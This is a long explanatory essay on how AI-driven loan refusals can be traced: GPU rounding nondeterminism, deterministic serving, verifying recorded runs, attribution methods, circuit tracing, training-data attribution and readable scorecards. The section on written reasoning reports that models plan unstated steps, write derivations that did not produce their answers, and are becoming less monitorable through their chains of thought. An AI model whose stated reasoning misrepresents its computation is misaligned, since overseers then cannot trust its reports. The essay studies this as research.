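The grouping depends on the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. A large batch provides enough work for each core to compute whole sums, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a sum of 1,000 products into four parts of 250, give each part to a different core, and then add the four subtotals. This rounds differently from a single running sum. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' traffic can alter an applicant's result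 even though their data never enters her calculation.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0, and received 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". One changed token can change the rest of a text, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, compared answers to the same requests with and without other traffic. The answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most had almost nothing in common.

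Low-precision formats round more coarsely. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1 therefore gives 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078125.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested what this does to whole answers. Four language models ran on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, always taking the most probable token. Each model ran in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. For one reasoning model with seven billion weights, more than 90 percent of the answers on a mathematics test diverged between set-ups in BF16, against 2.2 percent in a 32-bit format. On 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy across the set-ups was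 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in the 32-bit format.

The answers diverge where two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, but in another set-up "have" was ahead by 46.65 percent to 46.64. More digits make such reversals rarer, but 32-bit calculation doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore store the weights in 16 bits and calculate in 32, which uses 34 percent less memory than working fully in 32 bits and keeps divergence below 3.4 percent. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the order of addition can still change under this method, so identical answers are likely but not guaranteed.

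Mixture-of-experts models contain a jump much like the bank's cut-off. Each layer holds many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for every token and uses only the best few. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b uses 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. If the fourth- and fifth-ranked experts are almost tied, a rounding difference decides which one is used. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which one program generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems and a second program with the same weights processed the same text. About 10 percent of the routers chose differently, and 94 percent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

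Ma and colleagues recorded which experts the first program used and made the second use the same ones. This halved the measured gap between the two programs' probabilities and brought it close to the gap for a comparable model without experts. Such a record needs protection because expert choices reveal almost as much as the text itself (*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, 2026).

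Some of these models also limit how many tokens an expert may take. Once an expert is full, the model skips further tokens assigned to it, as *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) describes. An applicant's result could then depend on what other customers wrote, and nobody could replay it without their requests. This seems uncommon in current serving software. In Cankaya's tests, which included several mixture-of-experts models, the content of neighbouring requests never changed a result.

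### What it costs to remove the effect of server load

An operator who does not want to log batch sizes can instead stop them from affecting the output. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, to group each request's additions the same way at any batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 with the first version of the new kernels and 42 after an improvement.

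The developers of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, have since added modes of this kind. These modes can make a shared server much slower. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Switching on SGLang's deterministic mode for that request cut the whole server's output from 931 tokens per second to about 415. Their own system generates text at full speed, then uses fixed-size blocks to recompute the tokens of requests that need repeatable answers, and rolls back wherever the two versions differ.

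The slowdown from making runs repeatable has shrunk quickly. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) observes that many fast kernels already treat each request in the same way, and that results vary because the software switches between kernels as the batch changes. Its system keeps the fast kernels and fixes the choice in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the normal software, while the existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead from batch-invariant kernels built into a model of the largest class.

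Xin and colleagues also tested how server load affects individual answers by giving two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load, using the normal version of SGLang. Load alone changed the final answer on 33 problems for one model and on 16 for the other. Overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.3 percentage points because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. A bank that monitors only its average error rate would therefore miss changes that affect individual applicants.

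A system running in a "deterministic mode" may not be repeatable. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) varied the batch, how the software split long prompts, and the reuse of earlier calculations. On one Llama model, most of the deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang passed every comparison. On a Gemma model, every deterministic configuration failed some comparisons, and both vLLM configurations failed all 90 that varied how the prompt was split. Qin and colleagues built an alternative with a machine-checked proof that such choices cannot alter a result. It passed all 5,488 comparisons but runs more slowly than the normal modes.

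### Checking that the recorded run took place

A record helps only if it is accurate. A software firm could sell the bank one model and run a cheaper copy with its weights rounded to 4 bits. Faults can also be accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at the AI company Anthropic that stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks.

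Cankaya proposes that the operator store a cryptographic hash of one intermediate result near the end of each run. The hash is a short code that changes if any bit of the data changes. An auditor who replays the run must get the same code. The auditor can also check just a random sample of records. If one record in a thousand is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in a sample of k is 1 − 0.999ᵏ. For a sample of 3,200, that is 96 percent, however many records the firm holds. Sampling can expose a dishonest firm, but it leaves most applicants' own runs unchecked.

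When an auditor cannot match the operator's hardware and software exactly, Karvonen and colleagues feed the recorded text and random seed into a trusted copy of the model and work out which token it would have picked at each position. More than 98 percent of tokens match if the operator is honest, and most of the rest are near-ties. A model with 4-bit weights produces more and larger mismatches, and 300 tokens were enough to detect it almost perfectly. Because the method needs many tokens, it can show that a firm habitually runs the wrong model but is little help in checking a single "refuse" output.

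A cryptographic proof can verify a single run, and some types also keep the weights secret. The operator produces a short file showing that the stated weights and input lead to the stated output, and the auditor checks the file without repeating the run. For Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. Newer systems are faster, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts published proving times at about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Where developers gave a comparison, proving took 10 to 1,000 times as long as running the model without a proof.

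The proofs also differ in what they establish. Some replace parts of the network with approximations, whereas *Sable* (2026) proves every rounding step exactly. It is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token than an earlier system, partly because it uses a faster GPU, but it does not yet hide the weights. Proving only part of a run also saves time. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the operator first commits to the values at all the boundaries between 47 sections of the computation, then proves seven sections, five of them chosen at random. This took 22 percent of the time of a full proof, but if one of the 45 sections open to random choice were false, the check would miss it eight times out of nine.

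### The objection that a full trace explains nothing

A refused applicant could receive the entire trace and still not know why the bank refused the loan. For the scoring network with 50 inputs, the trace contains 15,100 multiplications, which would take about four hours to read at one per second. For a language model with four billion weights and a request of 6,000 tokens, it contains roughly 24 trillion, which would take 760,000 years to read at the same rate. Nothing in the trace shows that the debt mattered more than the address. A perfect replay also does not show that the score was right. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition of determinism while producing outputs its designers never intended.

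Engineers can concede all this and still defend replay, because it makes every later test repeatable. If a longer stay at the address lowers the risk in the toy network, the longer stay must account for the difference, since nothing else has changed. The same test could mislead with a language model on a busery server, because the answer might have changed without any edit, as it did for 33 of Xin and colleagues' 1,319 problems. If the bank keeps the weights, software and batch size fixed, its own staff, a regulator and the applicant's expert can all run the test and get the same number.

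The same method can show whether rounding determined a decision. A plain replay repeats the original rounding, but an auditor can keep the inputs and weights, change only the order of addition or the number format, and see whether the decision flips, as it does between 0.6000000000000001 and 0.6. The auditor still has to choose which inputs to change and by how much. Even in the toy network, a small change to the address and a large one gave different answers.

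## The case that the deciding factors can be computed from the network

Attribution researchers have developed general rules for choosing which changes to a loan application to test and for combining the results. They see tracing an output as assigning credit for it to the applicant's inputs, to parts of the network or to training examples.

### Dividing the output among the inputs

A single ReLU unit with two inputs is enough to show how the main methods work:

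f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Let x₁ be the applicant's debt and x₂ her missed payments, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and let f be a risk score. The score is 0 unless the inputs add up to more than 1. An applicant with the maximum of both, (1, 1), scores 1, and the bank refuses her.

The obvious approach, removing one input at a time, can count the same risk twice. If her debt drops to 0, the score falls from 1 to 0, so debt gets a credit of 1. Dropping her missed payments to 0 instead has the same effect, so they also get a credit of 1. Each credit correctly shows that the score would have been lower without that input, but the credits add up to 2, twice the output, so they cannot be shares of the score.

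Shapley values avoid the double counting. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a game's winnings among its players, which here are the inputs. The method starts from a baseline applicant, switches the inputs one by one to the real applicant's values, and records how much each switch changes the score. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes across all possible orders. With the baseline (0, 0), switching debt first adds nothing, since f(1, 0) is 0, and switching the missed payments then adds 1. In the opposite order, the missed payments add nothing and debt adds 1. Each input therefore receives 1/2.

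For n inputs, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all others have the baseline's. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, this share is always 1/2.

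Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, move all the inputs at once. One draws a straight line from the baseline x′ to the applicant x, measures at each point how strongly the output responds to input i, and adds up these responses along the line:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α and the score is max(0, 2α − 1). The score stays at 0 for the first half of the line, so its derivative with respect to each input is 0 there. In the second half, both derivatives are 1. Each derivative therefore integrates to 1/2 over α, and since each input changes by 1, each attribution is again 1/2.

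Shapley values and integrated gradients can divide the same score differently. For an applicant at (1, 0.5), who scores 0.5, Shapley values assign 1/4 of a point to each input, while integrated gradients assign 1/3 to debt and 1/6 to missed payments.

Both results add up to 0.5 because both methods satisfy an axiom called completeness, which requires the attributions to sum to f(x) − f(x′). Researchers use such axioms to defend their methods. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also lists "dummy", which requires that an input with no effect on the function receives 0, and "implementation invariance", which requires that attributions depend only on the function and not on how a program computes it. Implementation invariance resembles the transparency that Boche, Fono and Kutyniok call for, since it keeps the details of the computation out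 of the explanation. However, it applies to exact functions, while running a program on a real computer also introduces rounding.

In this example, the baseline matters more than the choice between the two methods. Suppose the bank compares the applicant at (1, 1) with someone at (1, 0), who has the same debt but has never missed a payment. Both methods now attribute the whole score to the missed payments. Switching the debt changes nothing because it is already 1, while raising x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients give the same result because the debt is the same for both people.

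Both divisions are valid. With (0, 0), the attributions explain why she scores higher than someone with no debt and a clean record, and with (1, 0), why she scores higher than an equally indebted person who always paid on time. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image as a baseline for image networks, but there is no equally natural "blank" applicant. A bank could use the average applicant or a typical successful one. The refused applicant cannot interpret the attributions without knowing which baseline the bank used.

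Some Shapley methods do not use a single baseline. Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP, the best-known family of these methods, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Only one division of credit satisfies Shapley's axioms for a given game, but *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that researchers define the game differently and so get different Shapley values. One approach fills in a missing input with what the other inputs suggest about it. Suppose a score rises with debt and depends on nothing else, but everyone in one district of the bank's records has high debt. Knowing the district then raises the expected score, so the district receives credit even though the model never uses it. *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives an example in which SHAP assigns substantial credit to an irrelevant input. It also reports speculation that Shapley values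 may be the only method that satisfies the "right to an explanation" in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Even if that were so, a bank would still have to choose which Shapley values to use.

Estimating Shapley values is practical for a scoring network. Exact values for 50 inputs would require running the network on every combination of switched inputs, about 1.1 quadrillion runs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the usual shortcuts, such as sampling combinations at random, fitting a weighted linear regression to the results, or exploiting the structure of a particular type of model. With 10,000 random orders, the bank's 15,301-weight network would run about 500,000 times. That takes 7.5 billion multiplications, or a few seconds on an ordinary computer. Since the score lies between 0 and 1, the standard error of each attribution would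 be at most 0.01. Integrated gradients need even less computation, because 100 points along the line require only 100 derivative calculations. These numbers may still not identify what decided an output, since researchers have proved impossibility results and found that methods disagree in practice.

### Tracing the steps inside a language model

Attributions to inputs leave out the model's computation between input and output. If a language model reads an applicant's documents and recommends a refusal, the bank may want to know whether the model inferred, say, that she had recently lost her job. In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a way to look for such intermediate steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude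 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic's customers were using at the time.

A language model alternates between two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each token, much as the middle layer of the toy network does. The individual units, or neurons, in MLP layers are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things.

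Ameisen and colleagues therefore begin by building a replacement model. They train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers using a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Researchers name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of about 235 are active at each token.

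The replacement is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on a small 18-layer model, using prompts that the original continued correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half of these prompts.

To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the replacement by adding its errors back in as separate "error nodes". They also fix the attention patterns at the values the original model computed. The output now matches the original exactly. Moreover, the input to each feature t becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network:

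contribution of s to t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

In the toy network, the same arithmetic gave the first middle unit's contribution to the output, 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. An attribution graph shows every active feature, input token, error and candidate output as a node, and every contribution as an arrow between nodes.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it. They score each node by the combined strength of all its paths to the output and discard the lowest-scoring nodes. The default settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and reduce the explained share of the behaviour by 20 percent. A person then groups features with related meanings.

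The graph describes the replacement model, so its arrows are only hypotheses about the original model. The researchers test them by suppressing or strengthening a group of features in the original and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the output changed to other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the output became "Sacramento". This swap would have been unlikely to work if the "Texas" features had represented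 something else.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even these explain just a small fraction of what the model did.

Some of the failures would matter to a bank explaining a loan decision. When asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model correctly answered B. The graph traced this answer to a feature marking B as the correct option. It did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that step took place in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. A similar explanation for a refused loan would be that the "refuse" feature was active. When the model was given a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the request were error nodes.

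In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features and measured the effect on other features. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later and much worse for effects many layers later, so the method is better for choosing which steps to test than for giving a finished account.

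### Progress since March 2025

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe how researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations reproduced and extended the work. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to show how attention patterns form, which addresses the gap in the multiple-choice example.

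Other researchers have dropped the replacement model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced a grammar task through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion weights. The model had to continue phrases such as "The athlete that the managers" with a verb in the right form. The researchers gave every neuron an attribution, kept those with the highest attributions, and set the rest to their average activity. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form. The researchers first computed the attributions with integrated gradients, then got better results with RelP, which needs one backward pass through the network instead of ten. No error nodes appear, because the neurons belong to the model itself.

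Two studies from November 2026 suggest that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what the neurons do. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

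Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output rather than what activates them. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the authorship of a Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure describes neurons in general, so it does not show the share of prompts for which someone could now explain the output.

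Grouping the features of one graph by hand can take one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do this for about five cents per heavily pruned graph. They tested the procedure on a model with two billion weights, using 100 questions like the one about Dallas, and it found the unspoken middle step in 97 of them. The right answer became less likely when they suppressed that step and more likely when they doubled its strength.

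But in the test about capitals, the researchers knew what to look for. Patel and colleagues applied the procedure to 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and had another model pick the ten most promising graphs. They found two of the ten interesting. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture how the model calculates. Tracing an unfamiliar loan assessment is closer to the Wikipedia test than to the capitals test.

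Developers have begun to try these tools on their current models. Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 before release in early 2026. A newer tool reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers without drawing a graph. Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved it in October (*Circuits Updates*, 2026).

Two leading teams have scaled back their aim of fully explaining a model. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of particular incidents. A bank that has to account for one refusal, like an investigator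 of one incident, does not need to decompose the whole model.

### Tracing an output to training examples

A network's weights come from its training data, so one can also ask which past loans led to the refusal. The direct test is to leave a loan out, train the network again and see how the applicant's score changes. Doing this for every past loan would be expensive, and influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

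change in f(x) if z is left out ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, ∇f(x) lists how the applicant's score changes with each weight, and ∇L(z) does the same for the error on the past loan z. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average error, which determine how far the weights would shift.

The simplest model has a single weight w and predicts the same risk for everyone. Suppose the bank trains it on 100 loans, 20 of which went bad, and measures the error on each as ½(w − y)², where y is 1 for a bad loan and 0 for a good one. Training gives w = 0.2. For a bad loan, the error's first derivative is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 and its second derivative is 1. If this loan is left out, the formula gives a change in predicted risk of −0.8/100 = −0.008. Retraining without the loan gives w = 19/99, a change of −0.0081.

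The estimate is less reliable for a deep network. The formula assumes that training has settled at a point of lowest error and that a small change in the data shifts the weights only slightly, but a network retrained from different random starting values can end up with quite different weights. Near-duplicates in the training data can also make the estimate misleading. If the network learned from fifty almost identical loans that high debt is dangerous, leaving out any one of them hardly changes the output, so each appears unimportant even though together they may have decided the case.

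The size of the model and its training data also limits the method. The bank's model has 15,301 weights, so H has 234 million entries, which an ordinary computer can store. For a language model with four billion weights, H has 16 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need derivatives for the training examples. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes influence functions as intractable for training data of trillions of tokens.

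Their own system searches for matching text instead. It covers the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public. The largest model's data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The system keeps an index of every position in this text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each position. To find the longest match from a given starting point in the model's response, it looks up where the text from that point would fall in the index. One of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest opening with that text, so each starting point needs only one lookup.

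OLMoTrace then keeps the matches with the longest and rarest wording, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks them by topic. For responses averaging 458 tokens, the search took about 4.5 seconds. In one case, a model solved a combinatorics competition problem, and OLMoTrace found one of the model's calculations, which gave 210, word for word in the training data.

A match proves that the text was in the training data, where the model could have learned it, but not that the model would have answered differently without it. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the retrieved documents as causes. Matching can also miss a true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables, where each new name interrupts the match. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on those longer than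 15 it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Loan application records consist of numbers rather than phrases, so the counterpart there would be a list of similar past loans, which would not prove cause either.

### Written reasoning as a trace

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A bank could file this text as its explanation for refusing an application. The applicant could read it, and nobody would have to examine the network's internal computations. But the text traces the factors behind the refusal only if the model's answer depended on the steps it describes.

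Circuit tracing has shown that a model can take steps it never writes down. The model used "Texas" to answer the prompt about Dallas, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A model can also compute things in a different order from the one in which it writes them. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line that ends with that word. They found this kind of planning in about half the poems they examined. A reader's comment on Anthropic's post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* compares this with a mathematics example from the same research, in which Claude settled on the final number first and then wrote steps leading to it that may look like a derivation but did not produce the answer.

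Recent measurements suggest that written reasoning is becoming less complete as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which means that a reader is less able to detect problems from it. If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention the applicant's postcode, that is therefore weak evidence that the postcode played no part, though neither result shows that a particular explanation is false.

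The bank can still use the model's written reasoning to decide what to test. If missed payments are the stated reason for the refusal, the bank can remove them from the file, run the model again under the same conditions, and see whether it still recommends refusal.

### Confirming a factor by intervention

An intervention has a definite result, while an attribution depends on the choice of baseline and method. If the bank sets the missed payments in the two-input example to 0 and leaves the debt at 1, the score falls from 1 to 0. This drop confirms that the missed payments mattered for this applicant, and everyone who repeats the test gets the same result.

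Swapping the Texas features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku for California ones changed its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which confirms that the answer depended on the state the model had inferred. In a similar test on the same model, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 as it added 36 and 59, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. Only the last digit was wrong, as one would expect if the model works out the last digit and the tens digit separately.

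Interventions can also reveal differences that attributions miss. Another score, g(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂), reaches 1 as soon as either input does. At (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients give each input 1/2 under both g and the original score f. But clearing either the debt or the missed payments lowers the applicant's score to 0 under f, while clearing only one of them leaves it at 1 under g. Testing each change separately, and then both together, shows which situation she is in.

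The second score, g, also shows why a negative result needs careful interpretation. Removing the debt has no effect, although debt alone would have been enough for the refusal. Large models contain similar backups. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. An intervention can also create a case that never occurs in normal use, such as an applicant with no income and large monthly savings, or a combination of internal activities that no real text produces. The model's response to such a case may reveal little about the original decision.

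An intervention therefore supports a claim about a factor that someone has already named, for a stated change and with everything else held fixed. It cannot show that the list of factors is complete. One can test each of the bank's 50 inputs and all 1,225 pairs, but there are soon too many larger combinations to test, and a language model has too many features to test even in pairs. Attributions narrow the search, and a model simple enough to read would make most of it unnecessary.

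## The case for models simple enough to read

A bank can avoid most of the search for deciding factors by scoring applicants with a model whose whole calculation fits on a page. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) made the most influential case for using such models wherever a decision can seriously harm someone. She criticizes the common practice of explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the simpler model always agreed with the original, the bank could use it instead. If the two agree for only 90 percent of applicants, the explanation is wrong for the other 10 percent.

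Even an imitation that makes the same predictions as the original model can use different factors, and so explain the original wrongly. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. But age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS may have used only those two factors.

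This argument is weaker against methods that work on the network itself, such as integrated gradients and interventions, because they don't use a second model. But the bank must still choose a baseline or a change to test. A readable model requires no such choice, because its calculation is the explanation.

### A scorecard as a complete trace

Rudin shows a five-item scorecard for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. The scorecard below is an invented equivalent for loans. The bank adds up the points and refuses anyone with 4 or more.

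| Factor | Points | This applicant | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt above half of yearly income | 3 | 90 percent of income | 3 |
| A missed payment in the past two years | 2 | one missed payment | 2 |
| Less than two years at current address | 1 | eight months | 1 |
| Savings of at least three months' income | −2 | none | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **6** |

The last column is a complete trace of the refusal. The applicant can check every entry and work out what would have changed the result. With less debt, she would have had 3 points and received the loan. A clean payment record alone would have given her 4 points, and a longer stay at her address alone would have given her 5, both above the limit of 3.

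The whole model is just as easy to check. The four factors allow 16 combinations. Four of these lead to refusal, and all four include high debt. A loan officer can also see what the scorecard leaves out. If the applicant starts a better-paid job next month, the officer knows the total does not reflect this and can take it into account.

Short forms also reduce clerical errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 4 percent of forms with four entries.

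A computer can learn the points from past loans. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if rule j applies to past loan i and 0 otherwise, and let yᵢ be 1 if the loan went bad and −1 if the customer repaid it. The computer then looks for whole-number points bⱼ between −10 and 10 that minimise

(1/n) · Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ · Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ · (number of non-zero bⱼ)

The first part is small when bad loans have high totals and good loans have low ones. The second part adds a penalty λ for every rule on the card, so a rule stays only if it improves the predictions enough. The best card is hard to find because 50 candidate rules allow about 10⁶⁶ scorecards. Rudin reports that specialised algorithms find it, or one close to it, within minutes if the number of candidate rules is moderate.

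### One curve per factor

The scorecard treats debts of 51 and 200 percent of income alike, but puts 3 points between 49 and 51 percent. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each rule with a curve:

z = b + f₁(debt) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(years at address) + f₄(savings)

The function 1/(1 + e^−z) then turns z into a probability, as in the toy network. Tracing a score means reading one value off each curve and adding these values to the constant b. If b is −1.25 and the applicant's four values are 1.30, 0.55, 0.15 and 0.10, then z is 0.85 and her risk is 70 percent.

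In a model of this form, Shapley values and integrated gradients divide z in the same way. Both attribute to debt the difference between f₁ at the applicant's debt and f₁ at the baseline debt, because no other input affects that term. The result still depends on the choice of baseline.

A plain GAM cannot represent a risk that arises only from a combination of factors, as in the earlier example where high debt and missed payments were each harmless alone. Many GAMs therefore add terms for pairs of factors, which one can draw as contour maps. The best-known version is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which builds its curves and maps from many small decision trees. Adding pairs brings back the question of how much of the output to attribute to each factor, but only within each pair.

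### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate on structured data (tables with meaningful columns such as income and debt). In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. The readable models did no worse than the opaque ones, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

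Newer tests mostly support her on credit data. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. For yes-or-no predictions it measured the AUC, which in credit scoring is the chance that the model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random customer who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The table shows results after tuning. The linear model is a weighted sum, much like a scorecard with fractional points.

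| Dataset | Linear model | EBM | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loan applicants | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.795 |
| Credit card defaults | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.788 |
| Home equity credit lines | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.979 |
| Shopping coupons offered to drivers | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.851 |

On the credit card data, the EBM ranks 783 out of 1,000 pairs of customers correctly, and the best opaque model ranks 788 correctly. On the German data, the gap is smaller than the variation between different splits of the data, which is about 20 pairs in 1,000. On the bankruptcy data, the EBM misranks 38 pairs in 1,000 and the best opaque model misranks 21, so the gap is small in absolute terms, but the EBM makes about 80% more errors.

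Outside finance, the gap can be much larger. When the models predicted the noise of an aircraft wing section, the EBM's typical error was 1.96 decibels, compared with 1.11 for the best opaque model. Based on the overall ranking across the 51 datasets, the top model is expected to beat the EBM on about five datasets in six. These results also slightly overstate the EBM's accuracy as a readable model, because Erickson and colleagues averaged eight copies, each trained on a different part of the data.

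Opaque models have improved since then. *TabAbax* (2026) reports that Kumo-Tabular, a model pretrained on other tables, won 95 percent of its comparisons in a ranking of 99 methods on 51 TabArena datasets. The gaps from 2025 may therefore have widened, including on credit data.

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven GAMs with seven common models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, the EBM did slightly better than the rest, and most of the others performed similarly, with no stable ranking. A bank that wants a readable model would have to try several of them on its own loans.

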